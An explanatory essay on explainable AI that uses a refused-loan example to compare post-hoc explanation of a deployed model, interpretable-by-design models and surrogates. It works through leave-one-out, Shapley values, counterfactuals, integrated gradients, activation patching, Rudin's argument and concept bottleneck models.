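# Explaining a model after training, training it to be explainable, or using an interpretable surrogate

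## Three ways to explain a model, and the argument for explaining the original

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the part of machine learning research concerned with explaining to people why an AI system gave a particular output. This is difficult because, for most of these systems, nobody writes down the rules for a decision. A training algorithm adjusts a large collection of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples, and people usually learn very little from reading the finished weights. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the term XAI to a 2004 paper and the idea to John McCarthy's 1958 proposal for programs that reason in a formal language people can follow. They link the more recent surge of interest to a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and to the EU's General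 Data Protection Regulation of 2018, which pushed companies and researchers to take a "right of explanation" seriously.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and the applicant asks why. Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the applicant might want to strengthen the next application, or to contest the decision if it rested on a false premise. The bank has three ways to find an answer.

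A bank can explain why a model refused a loan by examining the model as it stands. An analyst resubmits the application with a higher income, then with a smaller debt, and sees which change leads to an approval. If the bank has the model's weights, the analyst can also trace how the model computed a score from the numbers on the form.

The bank can train a new model that people can interpret directly, such as a points system in which each line of the form adds or subtracts a visible number of points. The bank then uses this system to make its decisions, and the points and their sum explain each one.

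Or it can keep using the old model to make decisions and fit a simple model to those decisions. The analyst collects several thousand past applications with the old model's decisions, trains a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) to reproduce them, and reads off this applicant's path through the tree.

The *target model* is the one whose behaviour the applicant wants to understand, here the model that refused the loan. It is also a *deployed model*, meaning that the bank already uses it and its weights stay fixed while anyone tries to explain it. A *post-hoc explanation* is one that an analyst computes from the target after training, without changing it. Designers plan for a *built-in explanation* through the model's architecture or training objective. The decision tree is a *surrogate*, a second model that people study in place of the target because it is simpler or easier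 to access. A surrogate can be large, as when an auditor who cannot open a company's language model studies a freely downloadable one instead.

### Explanation, faithfulness and intervention

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation, in terms humans can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. The definition is deliberately broad. If $f$ is the model, $x$ an input and $e$ a method of explanation, then $e(f(x))$ is a *local* explanation, which covers one output, and $e(f)$ is a *global* one, which covers the whole model. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator may want a global one. When the explanation is built in, Nauta and colleagues write $e = f$, because the model is also the method of explanation.

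Their definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it sounds to a human. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that his debts were too high. If he finds this convincing but the decision was actually based on his postcode, the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong, because a model trained on flawed data may have learned a nonsensical rule, which the explanation will then show. Nauta and colleagues stress that people cannot tell just by looking at a strange explanation whether the model reasoned badly or the explanation method misrepresented it. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that a false but convincing explanation is the more dangerous mistake, because it gives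 people unfounded confidence in a system.

So how would anyone find out what produced an output? The main tool is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input or to an internal variable, which the analyst makes in order to see how the output changes. Say the model gives the applicant a score of 0.42 and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. The analyst lowers the stated debt from 18,000 to 10,000, leaves everything else alone, and gets a score of 0.55. Write $x$ for the real application and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered one. The *attribution*, the number that records how much this part of the input contributed, is

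$$a = f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = 0.42 - 0.55 = -0.13.$$

The extra 8,000 of debt lowered the model's output by 0.13, which was enough to get the application rejected. Researchers use the same method with text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) delete one sentence at a time from a language model's prompt and record how far the odds between the possible answers shift. They note that this shift measures the causal effect of changing the input and is not a complete account of the mechanism inside the model.

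Post-hoc methods differ in how much access to the model they require. A *query-only method* needs only inputs and outputs, so the debt experiment qualifies. An *internal-access method* needs the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes) or the gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes, which software computes by working back through the weights). *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues, 2024) makes almost the same distinction using the terms gradient-free and gradient-based, and much of the literature uses black-box and white-box. In the loan case, the bank's engineers might have the model's weights, while the applicant's lawyer can only query the same model through a web form.

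### From two categories to three

Most of the literature divides the field in two. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else users can learn from it. In his account, a whole model is transparent if a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time, its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and its training algorithm is transparent if there is a proof that it will converge. Post hoc explanations include written justifications, visualisations and similar past cases. They often leave the mechanism obscure, but Lipton considers them useful because people explain their own decisions in much the same way, and because an opaque model can be interpreted like this without losing any predictive performance.

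Madsen and colleagues describe this division as a clash between two paradigms with incompatible beliefs. In the *intrinsic* paradigm, researchers hold that only models designed to be explained can be explained, a view Madsen and colleagues associate above all with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. These researchers also hold that such models can perform as well as opaque ones. In the *post-hoc* paradigm, researchers hold that opaque models can be explained too, even if doing so is hard, and that they will suit more purposes. The post-hoc approach also has a practical motive, because companies tend to choose an off-the-shelf, general-purpose model first and think about explaining it later. Madsen and colleagues side with neither paradigm and want new ones.

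Two-part schemes usually class surrogates as post-hoc, because engineers fit them after training the target. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists surrogate methods as one of five post-hoc families, alongside methods that use gradients and methods that perturb the input. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, equate all post-hoc explainability with building an additional explanatory model that stands between the system and the people who want to understand it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further still and treats every explanation as a surrogate. One fixes a set of causal questions about the target and a class of admissible explanations (such as circuits, linear probes or causal graphs), then looks for the member of that class that yields wrong answers least often.

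Other authors do treat surrogates as a separate category. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) divides the field into interpretable models, surrogate fitting and the direct generation of explanations, which is close to the bank's three options. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) is less consistent, calling the extraction of a simple model from a complex one a post hoc method in one passage and grouping the extracted models with the intrinsically interpretable ones in another.

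Which model an explanation comes from seems to matter more than when the surrogate was fitted. An analyst who reads a surrogate decision tree is inspecting a different model from the one that refused the loan. Everything she reports about the tree can be true even if the original model worked in some other way. An analyst who queries the original can also go wrong, by choosing uninformative changes to the input or reading too much into the outputs, but those outputs at least come from the model that made the decision. Sokol and Vogt call an explanation *endogenous* if its information comes directly from the model in question and *exogenous* if it comes from a separate one. They add that an endogenous explanation can be perfectly truthful even when an independent algorithm extracts it after the fact.

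LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the most popular methods in the field, falls between query-only methods and surrogates. It makes many altered copies of a single input, queries the target on each, and fits a linear model to the responses. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. The linear model is technically a surrogate, but it covers only the neighbourhood of one input and summarises the target's responses there. LIME is therefore probably best classed as a query-only method that contains a small surrogate. Its summary of the responses can be inaccurate.

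### The argument by elimination

With the three approaches apart, there is a tempting argument for explaining the original model, and for doing so from the outside. It runs:

1. Internal-access methods reach few models, because the companies that own the most widely used ones keep the internals closed.
2. Explainable training leaves out deployed systems, whose weights are already fixed.
3. A surrogate may give the same answers as the target for different reasons.
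4. Therefore, anyone who wants to know why a deployed model gave an output should query that model.

Each of these reasons appears in the introductions of recent papers. Chlenski and colleagues begin with the lack of access to a model's internals. They write that the standard tools for studying a network's mechanism need full access to the network, but most people use the leading language models through an API, which accepts inputs and returns outputs. At best, the API also returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to a few possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

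Poupart and colleagues recommend post-hoc methods particularly for existing models, where changing the architecture is impractical. Even if the bank in the loan case trains a points system next month, that system won't explain last month's refusal.

There is a weaker and a stronger objection to surrogates. The weaker one is that the surrogate sometimes gives a different answer from the target. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) objects that a surrogate that matches the target 99 per cent of the time is still useless, and possibly misleading, for one prediction in every hundred. The refused applicant's prediction could be that one. The stronger objection applies even when the answers match. Suppose the bank's model relies on debt, the tree splits on postcode, and the heavily indebted applicants in the bank's records all live in the same few districts. The two models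 would then agree on every past case. Chlenski and colleagues measure the two problems separately. *Prediction fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's, and *attribution fidelity* is how closely the attributions match when both models undergo the same interventions. A surrogate with high prediction fidelity and low attribution fidelity usually gives the same answer as the target but relies on different inputs.

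None of these authors makes the whole argument. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, probably come closest. They object that methods which look inside a model cannot be applied to language models behind an API, they see it as an advantage of post-hoc explanations that the system need not be retrained, and they warn that an auditor who explains a "mimic model" can get a different explanation by choosing a different mimic. But they do not conclude that one should query the original at length. They count 5,000 extra queries to explain one prediction with LIME's default settings and 500 with those of SHAP, its main rival, which they consider too expensive or infeasible for many systems. Their own method, which itself looks much like a surrogate, uses outputs that the system has already given. It fits a sum of simple functions, one for each input feature, to predict those outputs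 from whatever subset of the features is known.

Other authors accept only part of the argument. Poupart and colleagues want to explain the trained model directly, without redesigning it or extracting a simpler one, but most of the tools they recommend require access to its internals. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, start with models behind closed APIs and criticise some rival methods for needing fine-tuning or internal access, but then train a surrogate. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, come closer to the argument's conclusion. They explain a game-playing agent's action by searching for the smallest change in the situation that would alter its choice. Their search is exact and uses the agent's own behaviour, to avoid what they call the "fidelity gaps of surrogate models".

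### The missing premise

As it stands, the argument does not support its conclusion. Ruling out the alternatives leaves querying the deployed model as the only option, but does not show that it is a good one. The gap is easy to miss because the premises appeal to different standards. Closed internals and fixed weights make some methods impossible to use, whereas the objection to surrogates is about faithfulness. The argument doesn't apply that second standard to query-only explanations of the deployed model, so it needs a further premise that those explanations are faithful.

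Rawal and colleagues list three assumptions behind methods that perturb inputs and observe the outputs. The analyst must be able to submit new inputs. The system must treat artificial inputs the way it treats real ones, so that an invented applicant with a large income and no employment history is processed like an actual customer. The output must also be continuous and usually change when a few features do. A system that returns only "approved" or "refused" may give the same answer to a hundred altered applications, which tells the analyst little about which features affected the decision.

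The word "reasons" is also ambiguous. A model's reasons could be the inputs it depends on, meaning the ways its output would change if parts of the application were changed, and queries can in principle uncover those. They could also be the internal steps that led from the application to the refusal. Two models could take different steps and still respond identically to every possible query, so no query-only method could tell them apart. On this second reading, the objection to surrogates also applies to explaining the original through queries alone.

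## The case for explaining the deployed model after training

An explanation of the original model is at least about the model that made the decision. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that an analyst can compute a post-hoc explanation after something has gone wrong. That matters in legal proceedings, where a company may have to account for a decision that nobody questioned at the time. Banks already check the quality of their models after building them, so post-hoc explanation fits their existing procedures. Lipton noted that it also does not reduce the model's accuracy. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar accept that critics often call these explanations false, but they still think the approach could have more impact than interpretable design, which tends to be specific to one task and which companies rarely attempt.

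If an explanation method works on any model, users can also keep it when the model changes. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of a user who has learned to read one kind of explanation, and whose model is then replaced with a better one of a different type. If the method worked only on the old type, she has to learn a new kind of explanation. With a general method, she keeps the kind she knows and can compare how the two models treat the same case.

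A model's internals may not matter much to the person affected by its decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that people can understand a decision, contest it or improve their next application without an explanation of the system's internal logic. Even a toy network they trained had 941 weights, and listing them would not help a loan applicant. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Wachter and colleagues held in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, but they wanted companies to explain both approvals and refusals anyway.

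Probably the best argument for explaining a model that already seems to work comes from older work on image classifiers. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition that recognised boats by the water around them and horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. The organisers and participants missed the watermarks for years, until heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its contribution to the output, exposed the problem. An interpretable model trained as a replacement might never have learned the watermark rule, in which case explaining it would not have revealed what was wrong with the winner.

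*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers a philosophical defence as well, drawing on the view that a reliable process can justify a belief even when nobody can fully say how the process works. On this view, an approximate post-hoc explanation can still have a place in science, provided that it leads to hypotheses which researchers then test. Despite the paper's broad title, Oh is mainly concerned with what scientists can learn about the world from a model, and leaves out proprietary systems and generative models. The refused applicant wants to know about the model itself, so this defence doesn't help him much.

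### Removing one input at a time

The simplest query-only method is *leave-one-out*. It works like the debt experiment, except that the analyst removes a part of the input instead of altering it. She takes the change in the output as that part's attribution, then puts the part back and removes the next one.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of looking for a cause by comparing cases that differ in a single circumstance.

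An analyst usually can't remove an applicant's income from a loan form by leaving it blank, because the model needs a value for that input. She could enter zero, average the model's outputs over the incomes of many other applicants, or average over only the incomes of applicants who resemble this one in every other respect. Covert and colleagues argue that only the last of these is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The choice can change the attribution, so a careful analyst reports which method she used.

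With a language model, she can delete a sentence from the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues did this with BoolQ, a set of passages with yes-or-no questions, deleting 27,516 segments one at a time from 3,270 prompts. Their eleven models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they could reach only through APIs. They scored each output by its *log-odds*, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" a probability of 0.1, the log-odds are $\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.08$. If deleting the third sentence changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the log-odds fall to $-0.69$, and the third sentence's attribution is the size of the drop, 2.77.

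Log-odds have a convenient property here. The last layer of a language model produces a vector $z$, and the log-probability of a token $t$ is $z \cdot u_t - C$, where $u_t$ is a fixed vector for that token and $C$ depends on the whole vocabulary. An outsider can't work out $C$ from the few log-probabilities that an API returns. But it is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

$$\log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}).$$

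Two numbers from an API therefore exactly measure the model's final internal vector along one direction, but they don't show the rest of the vector or how the earlier layers computed it.

Now take a model that approves a loan if the applicant's income is high *or* there is a guarantor, and an applicant who has both. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, with income first. Then $f(1,1) = f(1,0) = f(0,1) = 1$ and $f(0,0) = 0$, and leave-one-out gives

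$$a_{\text{income}} = f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0, \qquad a_{\text{guarantor}} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 0.$$

The model uses only these two facts, yet both get a score of zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the same example, written as the logical expression "1 OR 1", and rightly say it is incorrect to conclude that both values are irrelevant. But the zeros correctly answer the narrower question of whether losing one feature would have changed the decision. An applicant would want to know this if she feared that her guarantor would back out.

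### Shapley values

To give both features credit, Štrumbelj and Kononenko look at every subset of the features. They use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, minus its output when none are. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

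$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the amount that feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. So an analyst can get the same number by revealing the features to the model in every possible order and averaging the change in output when $i$ is revealed.

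For the applicant with a high income and a guarantor, let an unknown feature count as absent. If income comes first, it moves the output from 0 to 1 and the guarantor then adds nothing. In the other order the guarantor gets the 1. The average is

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the guarantor gets one half as well.

This rule, the Shapley value, is appealing because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The attributions must add up to the whole change in the output. Two features that always add the same amount must get the same score, and a feature that never adds anything must get zero. If the analyst adds two games together, each feature's scores must add too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed a version of the Shapley value, called SHAP values, as a common measure of feature importance.

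The values of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ come from comparing the applicant with someone who has neither a high income nor a guarantor. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead treat all four combinations as equally likely. Someone who knew nothing about the applicant would then expect an output of $\tfrac{3}{4}$, which leaves $\tfrac{1}{4}$ to explain, so each feature gets $\tfrac{1}{8}$.

The choice of comparison group can also change how credit is divided among the features. The SHAP software's tutorial *Explaining a simple OR function* uses an invented shipwreck in which all women and children survive and all men die. To explain why a boy survived, the tutorial compares him with everyone on board, which gives being young a Shapley value of 0.38 and being male $-0.13$. When it compares him only with the people who died, being young gets 1 and being male gets 0. Both results are correct, so a Shapley value means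 little unless the analyst states the comparison group.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. For a prompt of 20 sentences, leave-one-out needs 20 altered prompts, while the exact Shapley calculation needs $2^{20}$, or just over a million. In practice, analysts estimate the values from a random sample of orderings or subsets.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. She learns about one altered application that the model would have treated differently, ideally the one closest to her own, and the explanation needs no attributions.

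To find it, Wachter and colleagues fix the model's weights and search for an input $x'$ that makes

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

as small as possible, where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance from the real input $x$. They raise $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. An analyst with only query access can run such a search by trial and error. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that follows gradients, so in their experiments the black box stayed closed to the applicant and open to whoever computed the explanation.

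A lot depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They used data known to produce a bias against black students. Then they asked what would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search assigned one black student a race of $-0.3$, on a scale where 0 stood for white and 1 for black. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it raised her grade average from 3.3 to an implausible 5.3. They got better answers by adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

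$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. This distance favours changes to few features. The same student would now have needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, and to be white.

That answer is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes one way to get a different output, and there may be others.

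A counterfactual that is true of the model may also not hold in the world. Someone who earns more because of a new job will also have been with the employer for less time, and the model may count that against her. Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent and defend this as good enough for, say, spotting an error in one's records. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) value these methods for working on any trained model, but find that the main algorithms lack a formal basis in causal theory and may show users spurious correlations. This is a serious objection to using counterfactuals as advice, but a weaker one if the applicant only wants to know how the model treats the numbers on the form.

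For the applicant with both a high income and a guarantor, the nearest refused application has neither. The table compares this result with the scores from the other methods. It also includes a method, described by Covert and colleagues, that reverses leave-one-out by adding a single feature to an otherwise empty input.

| What the analyst asks | Method | Income | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would losing this feature alone have changed the decision? | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
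| Would this feature alone have been enough? | Adding one feature | 1 | 1 |
| What is its share of the credit, compared with someone who has neither? | Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What is its share, compared with all four combinations equally? | Shapley value | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| What is the smallest change that leads to a refusal? | Counterfactual | remove | remove |

All five rows accurately describe the same model and the same applicant. When two analysts give different explanations, it helps to check whether they asked the same question before concluding that one of them is wrong.

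### Gradients

An analyst who has the model's weights can use the gradient as an attribution. One forward pass and one backward pass give a value for every input feature, without changing the input or the model. Words can't be varied by small amounts, so for text she takes the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent the words inside the model.

She can make only narrow claims from a gradient, because it describes the effect of only very small changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate this in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a small network that behaves much like the loan model. Its output is $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, which rises with the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $(1,1)$ both gradients are zero because the function is flat there, which is also why both leave-one-out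 scores are zero.

*Integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gets around this by taking gradients along a whole path. The analyst picks a baseline $x'$, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero. She moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

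$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Each gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each input gets an attribution of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate them.

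Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here but can differ. Suppose a bank lends up to the smaller of two limits, one based on income and the other on collateral, and an applicant's income limit is 1 and collateral limit is 3. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attribute the entire loan to the income limit because it is the lower one. Shapley values split the credit equally because the loan is zero if either limit is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function and numbers, and they concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

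They also require that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions, even if they compute those outputs differently. Integrated gradients meet this condition. So although the analyst needs access to the model's internals, she learns only how the outputs depend on the inputs, not which internal steps the model took.

### Reading and changing activations

Suppose a language model reads loan applicants' letters and answers "approve" or "refuse". To learn what steps the model takes to reach its answer, someone has to look at its activations.

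The analyst uses a *linear probe* to test whether an activation vector contains particular information. She collects a few thousand letters, labels each according to whether it mentions a guarantor, and records the activation vector $h$ at some layer. Then she trains a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, and tests it on letters that she held back. The model doesn't change. If the classifier does well, a weighted sum can recover information about guarantors from that layer, though the model may not use that information.

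A probe finds only what the analyst thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* starts without labels. It is a separate network, trained on a large number of activation vectors to rebuild each one from a few entries in a long list of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j c_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and the $d_j$ are the learned directions, often called features. Training pushes most of the coefficients $c_j$ to zero. The analyst looks at the texts that give a feature its largest coefficients and guesses what it represents. If one feature is active mainly on sentences in which somebody promises to cover a debt, she might label it "guarantor". Reading activations only lets her claim that the feature was active when the model approved the loan. To claim that it contributed to the approval, she has to set its coefficient to zero, put the altered vector back into the model and see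 whether the output changes.

Researchers can also measure how much each layer adds to the final score. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the layers add their outputs to a running total, and the model computes its answer from that total. Chlenski and colleagues describe a technique called direct logit attribution, which splits the log-odds into one term for each part of each layer. It requires the activations and some of the weights, and doesn't change the model. It measures only direct contributions to the total, so a layer that matters a great deal can get a small term if it mainly supplies information to later layers.

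*Activation patching* is the internal counterpart of the debt experiment. The analyst writes two letters that differ only in whether there is a guarantor, and runs the model on both. Say the log-odds of approval are 2.0 with the guarantor and $-1.0$ without. She runs the second letter again, but at one chosen place in the network she overwrites the activation with the one that she saved from the first letter. If the log-odds rise to 1.4, the patch has restored

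$$\frac{1.4 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.8,$$

or 80 per cent of the difference. She has changed an activation for the length of one run and left the weights as they were. Because this is an intervention, she can make a causal claim: for this pair of letters, the activation at that place was enough to restore most of the guarantor's effect. She can't assume the same for other letters, and a second place in the network might do just as well.

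### Asking the model for its reasons

With a language model, it is much easier to ask why it approved the loan. The answer will probably be fluent and easy to follow. In their survey, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar class natural-language explanations among the more abstract kinds, and note that these are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

When an analyst asks a model to explain a decision, the question and the decision become part of a new prompt, and the model generates a likely continuation one token at a time, as it would for any other prompt. The analyst hasn't removed an input, computed a gradient or read an activation. The explanation might still be correct, since the same weights produced the decision and information about it may carry over into the explanation. But the analyst can't tell from the text whether the explanation is correct.

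If the model writes out its reasoning before it decides, the written steps become part of the input to the decision. The analyst can then edit or delete steps and see whether the decision changes. That experiment would provide evidence for or against a hypothesis, drawn from the text, about what affects the decision.

Suppose the model's stated reason for approving the loan is the guarantor. The analyst deletes the guarantor from the letter, and the model still approves. The stated reason could still be true, because the applicant also has a high income and either would have been enough. The analyst has to delete the income as well. If the model refuses a letter with neither and approves one with only the guarantor, the guarantor can at least produce an approval without the income.

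## The case for building explanations into training

Removing inputs, following gradients and patching activations all take the trained model as it comes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that courts, hospitals and banks shouldn't accept such models in the first place. Her argument runs:

1. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the original.
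2. So an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere.
3. On structured data with meaningful features, interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
4. Therefore, people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

Whether 2 follows from 1 is a question of logic, while 3 is a claim about how models perform on real data. A reader can accept the inference from 1 to 2 without accepting 3, or accept 3 without the inference.

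### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Let $f$ be the bank's black box and $g$ a simpler model meant to explain it. If $g(x) = f(x)$ for every possible application $x$, the bank can replace $f$ with $g$. If no readable model can reproduce $f$, then by definition every readable $g$ disagrees with $f$ on at least one application, regardless of any experimental result.

Rudin's argument covers fewer explanations than her phrase "Explanations must be wrong" suggests. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model built to replicate most of a black box's behaviour, but many post-hoc explanations are not models of this kind. For example, the statement "With 8,000 less debt, the model would have approved this application" describes a single output, so it can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

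Rudin separately objects that explanations of this kind leave out too much. Heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one animal photograph. She also considers counterfactuals insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that flips the decision can differ from person to person. These objections are reasonable, but they don't follow from the logical argument.

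Rudin also worries about explanations that match a model's outputs but get its reasons wrong. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. She would prefer to call explanatory models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions".

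### How accurate interpretable models are

Rudin's main example of an interpretable alternative is a three-rule model that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the same data are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

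CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the optimal list is a hard search problem in general, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake with probability $1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$. For a form with three entries, the probability is 0.03. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms are common and have sometimes determined bail decisions.

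However, COMPAS isn't a very good stand-in for a complicated black box, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The match between COMPAS and CORELS therefore shows that three public rules can replace a secret formula, which matters for policy but is weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin's other evidence is more relevant. Standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well across many definitions and types of crime. In her work predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and her team gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and fixing them.

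Rudin derives a possible legal rule from this that would forbid anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) holds more broadly that one should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box for high-stakes decisions. Rudin concedes that some applications might need a black box, though she had yet to encounter one. She also admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build.

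This works best for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of prior offences. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and a three-rule model about individual pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin thinks designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but they first need meaningful features for the rules to use.

### Concept bottlenecks

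One solution is to have a network translate the pixels into meaningful columns. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a model into two parts. The first, $g$, takes a knee X-ray $x$ and predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second, $f$, predicts the severity of arthritis only from those ten values, so the whole prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$.

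For training they need X-rays for which radiologists have recorded both the severity $y$ and the concepts $c$. The task loss $L_Y$ measures the error in the final prediction, and the concept loss $L_C$ measures the error in the predicted concepts. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the two over all training examples $i$ and concepts $j$:

$$\sum_i \Bigl[\, L_Y\bigl(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\bigr) \Bigr].$$

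If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the radiologists' concepts. A larger $\lambda$ makes that layer match the concepts more closely. Koh and colleagues also tried training $g$ first and then fitting $f$ to its predictions, and training $f$ separately on the true concepts.

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is really an artefact can correct that one value and get a new prediction. She can also test a counterfactual, such as whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if the joint space value had been normal. Both work cleanly because $f$ takes only the concepts as input. If it also took the pixels, they could still affect the prediction directly after she changed a concept.

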